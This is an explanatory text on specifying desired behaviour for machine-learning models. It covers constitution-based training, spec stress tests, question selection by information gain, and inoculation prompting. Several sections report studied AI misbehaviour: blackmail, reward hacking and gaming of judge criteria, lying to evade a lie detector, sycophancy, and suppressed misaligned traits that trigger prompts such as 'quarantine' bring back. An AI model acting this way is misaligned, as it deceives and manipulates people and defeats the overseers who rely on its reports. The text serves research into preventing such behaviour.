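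The topic alone doesn't explain that success. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it using the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than without any of this training. The written principles therefore had much of their effect by improving the examples.

How well the principles work in this role depends on the model that applies them. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected conversations with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning than when they simply checked that the assistant hadn't done anything harmful. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations and so couldn't select for it.

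Training models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that had learned more of the constitution's content also tended to behave better. But even after this training, a model answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?". It had learned some of the principles as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting them.

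Anthropic was reporting on its own models, using its own training data and tests, and outsiders can't repeat most of the work. The sets of conversations also differed in more than whether they included reasons, since a rewritten answer may be better in many ways. I find the comparison between 15% and 3% fairly good evidence that correct actions alone can leave too much unspecified, but much weaker evidence that the stated reasons caused the whole improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also note that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

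### Principles that conflict

A longer document has more places where its principles can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs.

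Zhang and colleagues then gave over 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. To see whether disagreement indicated faults in a specification, they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. They chose it because they considered it the only detailed public specification at the time.

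All five models failed the check for compliance with the specification on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. In a finer comparison, the share rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. If five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that complies with it.

In some of these cases, the principles contradicted each other. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid enabling harm. When a user asked for risky information with a plausible research use, a model could break the first principle by refusing and the second by helping. In other cases, the spec had gaps. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the answers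 complied with the spec, although some were clearly more useful than others.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a conflict. A shared failure can also have another cause, such as a fault in the training of all five models. The judges were themselves language models, and they disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem in 48% of 5,000 answers, o3 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37%. On average, any two judges agreed about 72% of the time, whereas judges who flagged 40% of the answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.42, which counts as moderate.

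Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out two well-established theories was not factually accurate. The judges had the same text but disagreed about whether an omission can make a true account misleading, a question the word "faithful" also raises.

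Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find the passages that need a clearer definition or an example. For the summariser, the person could have two models grade the same thirty contract summaries, then read the summaries the models grade differently. If the grades differ because the rubric requires both "under 60 words" and "every exception", the person has to decide which criterion takes priority when a contract has twelve exceptions.

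## Choosing which questions to ask the person

A question is useful if its answer distinguishes between solutions the learner might still adopt. Most questions don't do this well. For example, if the person judges another hundred pairs in which the faithful summary is also the shorter one, "prefer faithful" and "prefer short" will both fit the judgments as well as before. Asking how to summarize a contract with twelve exceptions is more useful because the person has to make a decision that the rubric left open.

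### Weighing effort against agreement

An elicitation policy is a procedure that interacts with a person to produce a specification before anyone trains or prompts a model. Li and colleagues, whose 2023 paper defined a task as a function from inputs to outputs, look for the policy with the lowest average value of

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification the policy produces, and C(s) is the time and mental effort it requires from the person. The function f gives the person's own answers, f̂(s) is the model the learner builds from s, and A measures how much the two disagree. The constants α and β set how much effort a given improvement in agreement is worth.

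The specification affects agreement only through f̂(s), so its value under this objective already depends on the learner. Settling more cases does not by itself improve the objective. If a model would have chosen the right format anyway, a question about format gives the person more to answer without reducing the disagreement. The same question might be the best one to ask for a model that would have chosen the wrong format.

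Li and colleagues tested several policies with 388 participants, giving each person five minutes. GPT-4 asked the questions and then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Depending on the task, these were about which online articles they would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings they would accept as email addresses. Some participants answered open questions or yes-or-no questions. Others judged edge cases that GPT-4 invented, such as an email address with a plus sign in it. For comparison, another group wrote prompts describing their preferences, and in the article task two more groups labelled existing articles.

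The score compared the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer with the probability it assigned before any interaction. GPT-4's questions and edge cases did better than written prompts in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when faster learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than prompts in all three domains, though the study was too small to rule out chance in the bread task. For articles, open questions did clearly better than labelling. Most participants found the interactive methods no more demanding than writing a prompt.

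For email addresses, only asking about edge cases did significantly better than asking nothing, and written prompts made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The study had about 20 to 30 people per method in each domain, so it is reasonable evidence that a model's questions can work better than a person's own description, but weak evidence about which kind of question is best.

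### Expected information gain

Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that language models are better at writing solutions than at thinking of questions that tell solutions apart. In their method, the model first writes a sample of solutions that fit the specification so far and proposes several questions. It then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were the intended one, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

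EIG(q) = H(h) − Σₐ P(a | q) · H(h | q, a)

Here h is the intended solution, a is a possible answer to question q, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy equals −Σ p log₂ p for probabilities p, which is one bit for a fair coin. The gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it.

If all the candidate solutions are equally likely and each one determines the answer to the question, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. With 16 candidates, an even split gives 1 bit of information, while a question that singles out one candidate gives an average of 0.34 bits. In an animal-guessing game, questions chosen this way worked better than questions the model generated directly. They also helped on programming tasks, where each question was a test case and the answer became a new requirement. The advantage was smaller for more capable models.

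An even split is worth little if the person's answer is unpredictable for some other reason. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, allow for this by using an equivalent form of the formula:

EIG(q) = H(a | q) − Σₕ P(h) · H(a | q, h)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how much of that uncertainty would remain if the intended solution were known. In the paper's example, a player is trying to identify a famous man. "Is he European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because even someone who knew who the man was would be almost as unsure of the answer.

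Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Full information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Full information gain, with unchecked candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

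In the first three rows, the candidates matter less than the choice of question, but in the last row, poor candidates can hurt performance. In the full method, the model discards candidates that contradict earlier answers and tries to keep the rest diverse. Without those steps, GPT-4o often did worse than when it asked directly.

Averaged over the six models, the full method raised the success rate by 37.4 points compared with asking directly. The gain was about 40 points for both GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, so, unlike the gain Kobalczyk and colleagues found, it did not shrink for more capable models. However, the models all date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions without the method.

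Preferences are harder to guess than animals because there is no fixed list of them. Choudhury and colleagues also had models ask 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions about films, and the full method improved the recommendations. Choosing questions only because their answers were hard to predict did no better than asking directly.

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started from complete profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. They then trained a small model to ask for the piece just removed. It learned to ask about genres before directors. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about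 one criterion from information about how all the criteria are connected. For example, a reader's answer about deadlines might also reveal a lot about whether they want penalties and notice periods.

Language models played the users in the Twenty Questions and film experiments. Li and colleagues found that simulated people were a fair guide to real people for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions, so the gains in the Twenty Questions and film experiments may not carry over fully to people with complicated views.

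### Three possible questions about summaries

The person with the summariser can apply the formula to three pairs of summaries. The learner's weights, which are made up for this example, were 0.05 for "prefer faithful", 0.60 for "prefer short" and 0.30 for "prefer the summary that copies more phrases". The table leaves out the other bad rules, which have a combined weight of 0.05, to keep the sums simple.

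| The faithful summary in the pair is | Rules that would choose it | Gain in bits, learner's weights | Gain in bits, equal weights | Share of "prefer faithful" after the person chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shorter and copies more | all three | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| longer and copies less | "prefer faithful" | 0.30 | 0.92 | 100% |
| longer and copies more | "prefer faithful" and "prefer copying" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 14% |

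With the learner's weights, the formula selects the last pair because it splits the weight most evenly. But the person should choose the middle pair, because their answer to it removes both shortcuts. Answering the last pair would leave "prefer copying" with six times the weight of the intended rule.

The formula goes wrong here because it needs the probability that a person wants each rule, while the learner's weights give the probability that training would produce it. A learner may drift towards short summaries 60% of the time even if hardly anyone wants brevity above all. Kobalczyk and colleagues saw a similar problem in the animal game. Their questions worked much better when the method for choosing them treated every sampled solution as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities.

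With equal weights, the last two pairs tie. A program that didn't know what the person wanted could reasonably ask about either, and might need to ask about both. The person does know, so, like the teacher in machine teaching, they can pick the case whose correct answer removes the largest share of the learner's weight.

The error in the unfaithful summary should also be easy to see. If someone who wants faithful summaries would miss the error half the time and then choose the shorter summary, the middle pair's gain under equal weights falls from 0.92 bits to 0.32. An open question, such as "what makes one summary better than another?", could separate all three rules at once and provide up to 1.58 bits, if people describe their preferences accurately. The participant with the .edu address did not.

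### Making models disagree

These calculations need a list of possible rules, and the person may never have thought of copied phrases. The learner can supply the alternatives itself. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), which looks for the best of several language models, shows why this approach is closely related to information gain. If two plausible candidates respond similarly to a query, the correct response is unlikely to separate them, so the informative queries are those where they differ.

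Retraining with different seeds may not produce such differences. The CoinRun agents, for example, all ran to the right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore force the models apart. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The method has three steps:

1. Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, and require each head to label the training photographs correctly.
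2. On unlabelled photographs from the intended setting, penalise the heads for making statistically dependent predictions. One head may then use the animal and another the background.
3. Ask a person to label the photographs on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The second step penalises dependence, not just agreement, because a head could give the opposite answer on every new photograph while still using the same feature.

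Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed the bird on its matching background. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, and using the labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%. With the penalty, accuracy was 82.4%, so the labels helped little until the candidates differed in the right way. In this setting, their method also did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

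It works less well when the intended feature is hard to isolate. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, it reached 55% accuracy on the worst group, while a competing method tuned with group labels reached 81%. It also needs unlabelled cases in which the features predict different labels. A person could train two reward models on the comparisons and train them to disagree on pairs of contract summaries, but this would not separate faithfulness from length if the faithful summary were the shorter one in every pair.

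### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

When a person has already given demonstrations, some features need more questions than others. Merker and colleagues' robot uses its diagnosis of the demonstrations to sort features into those the person taught well, those that matter to the task but were taught poorly, and those that don't matter.

The robot then uses the demonstrations to summarise its beliefs about the person's reward as a normal distribution over the weight of each feature. It edits that distribution before asking any questions. The numbers below are an invented example for a robot that carries coffee.

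| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief after the demonstrations | Edited belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | taught well | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person | taught poorly | −0.3 ± 0.1 | almost any value |
| Distance from an apple | irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | close to 0 |

Without the edit, the robot is wrongly confident that the user wants it to come close to people, so the expected information gain from asking about this is low. Once the edit has flattened that belief, the same formula favours pairs of movements that differ in their distance from the person.

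In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this with ordinary information gain, which keeps the original beliefs. Across 20 combinations of scenes and poorly taught features, the edited beliefs gave a 13.0% higher reward after five questions and an 11.3% higher reward after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, but it occurred after four questions in one combination, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user would gain. Summarising the beliefs as a normal distribution without editing them made the results worse, so the benefit came from the edit.

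If the robot mistakenly diagnoses a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it throws away good information and has to ask for it again.

The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues tested this explanation and the edited beliefs, separately and together, against a condition with neither. Twelve people each answered ten questions in each of two tasks under all four conditions. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, so the study didn't test the method for finding poorly taught features.

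In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first and then made the learned reward worse. A person who attends only to the distance from people doesn't show how to balance it against the distance from the laptop. Similarly, if the person were told to look only for missing exceptions, the summariser might learn that exceptions matter but not how much longer a summary should be to include them.

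### When answers mislead

Choosing questions to separate the listed candidates is risky when the intended solution isn't among them. Suppose the person wants faithful summaries that always include deadlines, but the list contains only the three rules in the table above. The person's answer to the middle pair rules out both shortcuts and leaves "prefer faithful" as the only candidate. The calculated uncertainty is then zero, so the formula assigns no value to a question about deadlines.

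Language models make a missing candidate more likely, because they tend to concentrate on a few possibilities. Choudhury and colleagues found this even with careful prompts. Kobalczyk and colleagues got more varied candidates by asking for a "diverse, and representative" set. Another safeguard is to check the last remaining candidate. In the method of Choudhury and colleagues, which follows the rules of Twenty Questions, the model names that candidate and asks whether it is right, and a "no" shows that a candidate was missing. For the summariser, the equivalent is to show the person a few summaries written under the remaining rule and ask what is wrong with them. Some of these should be summaries of contracts picked at random, because contracts chosen to separate the old candidates may not reveal the missing one.

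A wrong answer can also remove the intended solution from the list of candidates. Choudhury and colleagues reduce this risk by rejecting a candidate only when it makes one of the person's answers very unlikely.

People may still be making up their minds as they answer, especially if they have never considered how a 60-word summary should handle a contract with twelve exceptions. Choosing questions by information gain assumes that they already have a fixed solution in mind, which the learner has to discover. Montazeralghaem and colleagues' simulated users say "I don't know" when their profile has no answer. Real people often pick an answer anyway, and the learner then treats a guess as evidence. Repeating an important question later with a different contract would show how firm the answer was.

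The questions may influence what people want. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often participants said yes to each test case after talking to GPT-4 versus after writing a prompt, and saw no difference. But the comparison used group proportions, so it would miss opposite changes that cancelled out. Participants could also look back at their conversation while judging the test cases, which may have kept their answers consistent with it. Talking about news articles for five minutes is also a mild test. A long series of multiple-choice questions about contracts could easily persuade someone that the listed options were the only ones.

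### When to stop

The elicitation objective contains a stopping rule. Another question is worth asking as long as the improvement in agreement that the person expects, multiplied by β, exceeds the added effort multiplied by α. Kobalczyk and colleagues similarly subtract a penalty for each answer from its information gain, but their experiments use a constant penalty and a fixed number of questions, and they leave the problem of when to stop to future research. Information gain alone is a poor guide, because an answer can provide a full bit of information about a difference that would never affect a summary anyone reads.

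Suppose the person has excluded both shortcuts. The intended rule then has a weight of 0.05, and so do the remaining bad rules combined, so a learner that samples among them fails half the time. If each further question halves the weight of the bad rules, the chance of failure after k questions is 1/(2ᵏ + 1). Suppose also that a failure takes the person 1,000 minutes to repair and each question takes five minutes.

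| Further questions | Chance of failure | Expected minutes saved by the latest question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 33% | 167 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 52 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 4 |

The person should stop after seven questions, because the eighth would take more time than it saves. If a failure wasted only 100 minutes, they should stop after four. A learner that always picks the rule with the highest weight would normally need no further questions.

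Nobody can do these calculations accurately for a real model, because nobody has listed most of the remaining rules. A person can instead have the model predict their answers to new cases before they answer. If it predicts 59 randomly chosen cases in a row correctly, the person can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 5% of such cases. A run of correct predictions on cases the model chose is weaker evidence. So is a score that has stopped improving, because this can also happen when the questions are poor.

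A person's feeling that they have covered everything is also a poor reason to stop answering questions. In the article task, Li and colleagues asked people who had written prompts to rate from 1 to 7 how well they had covered their preferences. The average rating was 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. The person specifying the summariser should therefore read a few real contracts before deciding they have answered enough questions.

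## Changing the training context when the specification cannot be fixed

Reading real contracts may show the person that some of the training data are faulty. Suppose the data include an archive of contract summaries written in plain language, but 90% of them leave out the exceptions. Correcting them would take a lawyer months, and discarding them would lose the examples of plain language. Another option is to keep the summaries as they are and change the prompts paired with them in training, so that the model learns something different from the same data.

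### How inoculation prompting works

In 2025 two groups of researchers discovered that they were testing the same idea, and that October both published it as inoculation prompting. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the unwanted trait in the training data.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this trait, such as "leave out any exceptions". The responses stay the same.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
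4. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) suggests that this works by making the training data less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning makes each training response more probable, and a response that was already probable requires little change. Suppose the model leaves out the exceptions in 5% of its own summaries, and in 80% when an inoculation prompt tells it to. A training summary without exceptions then carries 4.3 bits of surprise under an ordinary prompt (log₂ of 1/0.05), but only 0.3 bits under the inoculation prompt. The summary's plain language is about as surprising under both prompts, so the model still learns it. What the model does learn about dropping exceptions tends to depend on the instruction, which is absent in deployment. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the prompt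 already accounts for the unwanted trait, so the update doesn't have to.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on other questions with a prompt that asked only for a helpful and concise assistant. After ordinary training, it gave 2% of its answers in capitalised English. After training with the prompt "You always respond in Spanish", it did so 75% of the time, although no training example contained capitalised English. That share fell to 35% when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

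A training prompt can also rely on something the model learned earlier. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and another, Bob, speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too, because it had not learned to connect Alice with German. In another version of the experiment, one of the two names was much less effective than a direct description of the trait.

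They also applied the method to the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code and other narrow data can cause. A single system prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the effect for three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A placebo prompt worded much like an effective one, but without mentioning errors in the code, did not help.

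### Four flawed datasets

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still learn something useful from flawed data. They trained each model at least five times in most experiments, and tested it without the training prompt.

| Model | What the training data showed | What the training prompts said | Effect compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
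| Qwen 2 7B base | Code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs | Write code that works only for that test | More correct solutions and fewer that exploit the test |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | High ratings for all restaurant reviews that mention ambiance, low ones for the rest | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise and agreement for users whose maths was always right | The user's solution is correct | Usually less agreement with wrong solutions, and slightly worse maths |
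| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but abusive replies to forum posts | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five prompts |

The restaurant and maths data are underspecified, because a model that judged each review on its merits, or checked the user's answer, would also fit them. The coding data are misspecified, because a correct general solution would not match the training responses. Fixing misspecification normally means correcting the data, but here the prompt makes each faulty response a correct answer to a different request. With two of the four coding prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, although every training example was faulty. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

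The maths result has held up less well. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake; a model can stop agreeing with wrong answers without learning to give right ones.

### Choosing the training prompt

Wichers and colleagues propose a way to choose a prompt without training a model on each candidate. The developer gives each prompt to the original model, measures how often the unwanted trait appears, and picks the prompt that elicits it most. Across the prompts they tried, the correlation between this measure and success after training was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the forum replies, and 0.57 for both the maths and a second coding model. The rule failed in the first coding experiment because none of the prompts elicited the trait from the original model. Those prompts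 still worked in training, so elicitation before training can't fully explain why the prompts work.

A simple model explains why the rule should work:

T(after) − T(before) = k × (T(data) − T(prompted))

T(before) and T(after) are the levels of a trait under an ordinary prompt, before and after training. T(data) is its level in the training data, T(prompted) is its level in the original model under the inoculation prompt, and k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is removed. The table applies this to the contract archive, using invented numbers.

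| Trait | Before | In the data | Prompted | After ordinary training | After inoculation, k = 1 | After inoculation, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out exceptions | 5% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 15% | 10% |
| Uses plain language | 20% | 95% | 20% | 95% | 95% | 57.5% |

A low k suppresses the unwanted trait a little further but loses half of the improvement in plain language. The prompt must also not affect the wanted trait. If the prompt "leave out any exceptions" made the original model write plainly 80% of the time, training would raise plain language only from 20% to 35%, even with k = 1.

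Wichers and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training responses were playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity stopped the model from learning brevity but kept nearly all the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic. In these tests k was usually close to 1.

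Small changes in wording can make a prompt much less effective. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a user explicitly asked.

### Recontextualization

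Inoculation is riskier in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a prompt asking for bad behaviour can make the model explore bad strategies. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training, so the risk doesn't rule the method out.

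Recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, avoids the problem by using different prompts to generate outputs and to train on them. The model first writes outputs under a prompt that is neutral or discourages the misbehaviour, and the flawed reward scores them as usual. The model then trains on these outputs under a more permissive prompt, such as one that asks for the misbehaviour. Training on good outputs therefore teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt allows otherwise, and training never reinforces bad outputs as a response to a request for good behaviour.

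In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote fifty answers to each task, and a judge used easily gamed criteria, such as keywords or length, to choose one for training. Ordinary training taught the model to game the criteria. Recontextualization reduced gaming below its level before training, and a general prompt about overfitting to the criteria worked better than one that described the particular exploit. In another experiment, which rewarded a base model for both quality and flattery, recontextualization kept the quality and reduced the flattery.

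A third experiment used a lie detector that caught only 70% of lies, and rewarded undetected lies more than honest answers. Recontextualized models lied less and scored higher on a reward that counted every lie as zero. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also prevented lying, but it held back the training reward more than recontextualization did. However, Azarbal and colleagues later found that a side effect of their training algorithm had helped, and that random prompts did about as well. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the meaning of the prompts mattered.

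When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training already made the model more honest, and recontextualization led to lower training reward and lower true reward than ordinary training did. A developer who doesn't know how good the reward is may therefore lower the true reward by using recontextualization when it isn't needed. The method can also weaken instruction following, which fell by about 2% on one test in the flattery experiment. A likely reason is that the prompts often don't match the outputs. At the start of the lie detector experiment, only a quarter of the outputs were deceptive, but training could pair every output, honest or not, with an instruction to lie.

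### When the suppressed trait returns

If the model learns to show the trait only when it sees the training prompt, similar prompts may bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on data that made it identify with a notorious dictator, using an inoculation prompt that asked it to answer as a well-known historical person might. The trained model never identified with him when it had no system prompt, but it did so 90% of the time with the training prompt. Close paraphrases of that prompt also brought the trait back strongly.

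Less obvious prompts can also bring a trait back. After inoculation with a different prompt, about role-playing, the model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. But the rate rose significantly when a system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that brought a trait back most strongly put the model into internal states close to those of the training context, and this similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two sizes of model in one family.

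This dependence on context also makes the successes harder to interpret. Riché and Warncke show in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Wanted traits can disappear this way too. In their tests, rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next restored the wanted trait, but also some of the unwanted one.

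The failure of placebo prompts suggests that this isn't the whole effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three base models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts eliciting the trait did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing.

Researchers have tried to narrow the range of prompts that bring a trait back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates only the examples that contain the unwanted trait and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or negated prompts. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the trait spread less to related prompts when inoculated training also included examples of the model reporting on itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces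 the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. This worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment, and the paper's analysis suggests that it hides the behaviour without deleting it.

### Adapters and midtraining

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They train the adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the flawed data. They then discard the first and deploy the second. For the contract archive, the first adapter could learn from news summaries that omit important facts, since adapters trained on unrelated material worked about as well as those trained on matching material.

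This helps when no prompt can elicit the trait. In one of nine experiments, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model couldn't yet use. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, but with inoculation prompting it still learned the cipher. The basic adapter also left no surprising triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting left several, and an automated search also found none. It suppressed unwanted traits strongly but retained less of the wanted ones. Variants that adjusted the adapter's strength retained more, but they suppressed unwanted traits less and left some triggers. The margins of error across all nine experiments are too wide to say how much better adapters are overall.

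In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) start before fine-tuning by training the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. They then fine-tune the model on harmful advice with that token in the system prompt, and test it without the token.

In a model with 120 billion parameters, this reduced harmful advice from 49% to 21% and misalignment on other topics from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further and worked about equally well on other topics. The same settings were not consistently effective in a smaller model and had mixed results in a larger one. Increasing the documents to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse, possibly because the model learned the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it.

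The trait returned despite the new token. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with prompts that placed it in a mode with an ordinary English name.

| Mode named in the test prompt | Harmful advice | Misalignment on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" raised harmful advice back to roughly the level seen without any protection. None of these prompts had any such effect before the harmful fine-tuning.

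In a reinforcement learning experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the model both for harmful advice and for obeying precise formatting instructions. The model then gave more misaligned answers when questions included such instructions, even without the token. The format had become an unintended trigger. This hardly happened with inoculation prompting, perhaps because its prompt already accounted for the bad behaviour and left little for the format to explain.

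### What the person still has to specify

The same archive can teach a model to drop exceptions or to write plainly, depending on the training prompt. This supports judging a specification by what a particular learner does with it. So does the experiment in which Alice's name worked only for a model that already knew she spoke German. But the person also supplies the prompt, so adding a description of the fault to it changes the specification even though the responses stay the same.

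Writing one sentence takes far less effort than correcting thousands of summaries, but the person writing it has to know about the fault. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that fine-tuning on fixed data seems to need quite specific prompts, which assumes that the developer knows how the model will misbehave, while general prompts worked well for Anthropic in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues used a single prompt for three datasets, which shows that a general description can sometimes be enough for fixed data too. A person who hadn't noticed the missing exceptions might try "these summaries contain serious mistakes", but would have no way to measure whether the prompt had elicited the right mistakes.

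Describing the fault doesn't show the summariser the correct behaviour either. The summariser has to be able to find an exception and state it accurately already, because the archive contains few examples of this.

The person also has to consider which deployment prompts might resemble the training prompt. A publisher could reasonably ask for "the main points only, without the small print", which is close to "leave out any exceptions". Before relying on the inoculated summariser, the person should test it with requests like that on contracts whose exceptions they already know.

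## Checking adequacy before deployment

Someone may test a summariser on thirty contracts and find that it kept every exception. Before judging the specification finished, they need to know what that result implies about other contracts and about other models trained from the same specification.

### What a clean result rules out

Accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data can expose a bad rule only if that rule disagrees with the intended one on something the source contains. On 200 held-out pairs, "prefer short, except in these fifty pairs" would get about ten wrong. But if all the texts are news stories, "keep the exceptions" and "keep the exceptions in news stories" get the same score, however many held-out pairs are tested.

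A stress test on contracts can distinguish the two rules. A result with no failures is stronger evidence when the test includes more cases. If the summariser fails on a share q of such cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is roughly 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Failures per million summaries at that rate |
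|---|---|---|
| 59 | above 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | above 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The last column matters for widely used systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough, because even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. Thirty thousand careful checks are more than most people could make, and they could still miss a failure rate of a hundred bad summaries per million.

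The 0.1% figure also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 cases are 30 contracts with 100 rewordings each, and failures depend mainly on the contract, the effective number of trials is closer to 30. Finding no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of case in the test. Suppose 2% of the publisher's contracts are leases with more than ten exceptions, and the test contains none. The summariser could fail on every one of them, and its failure rate in use would then be twenty times the limit.

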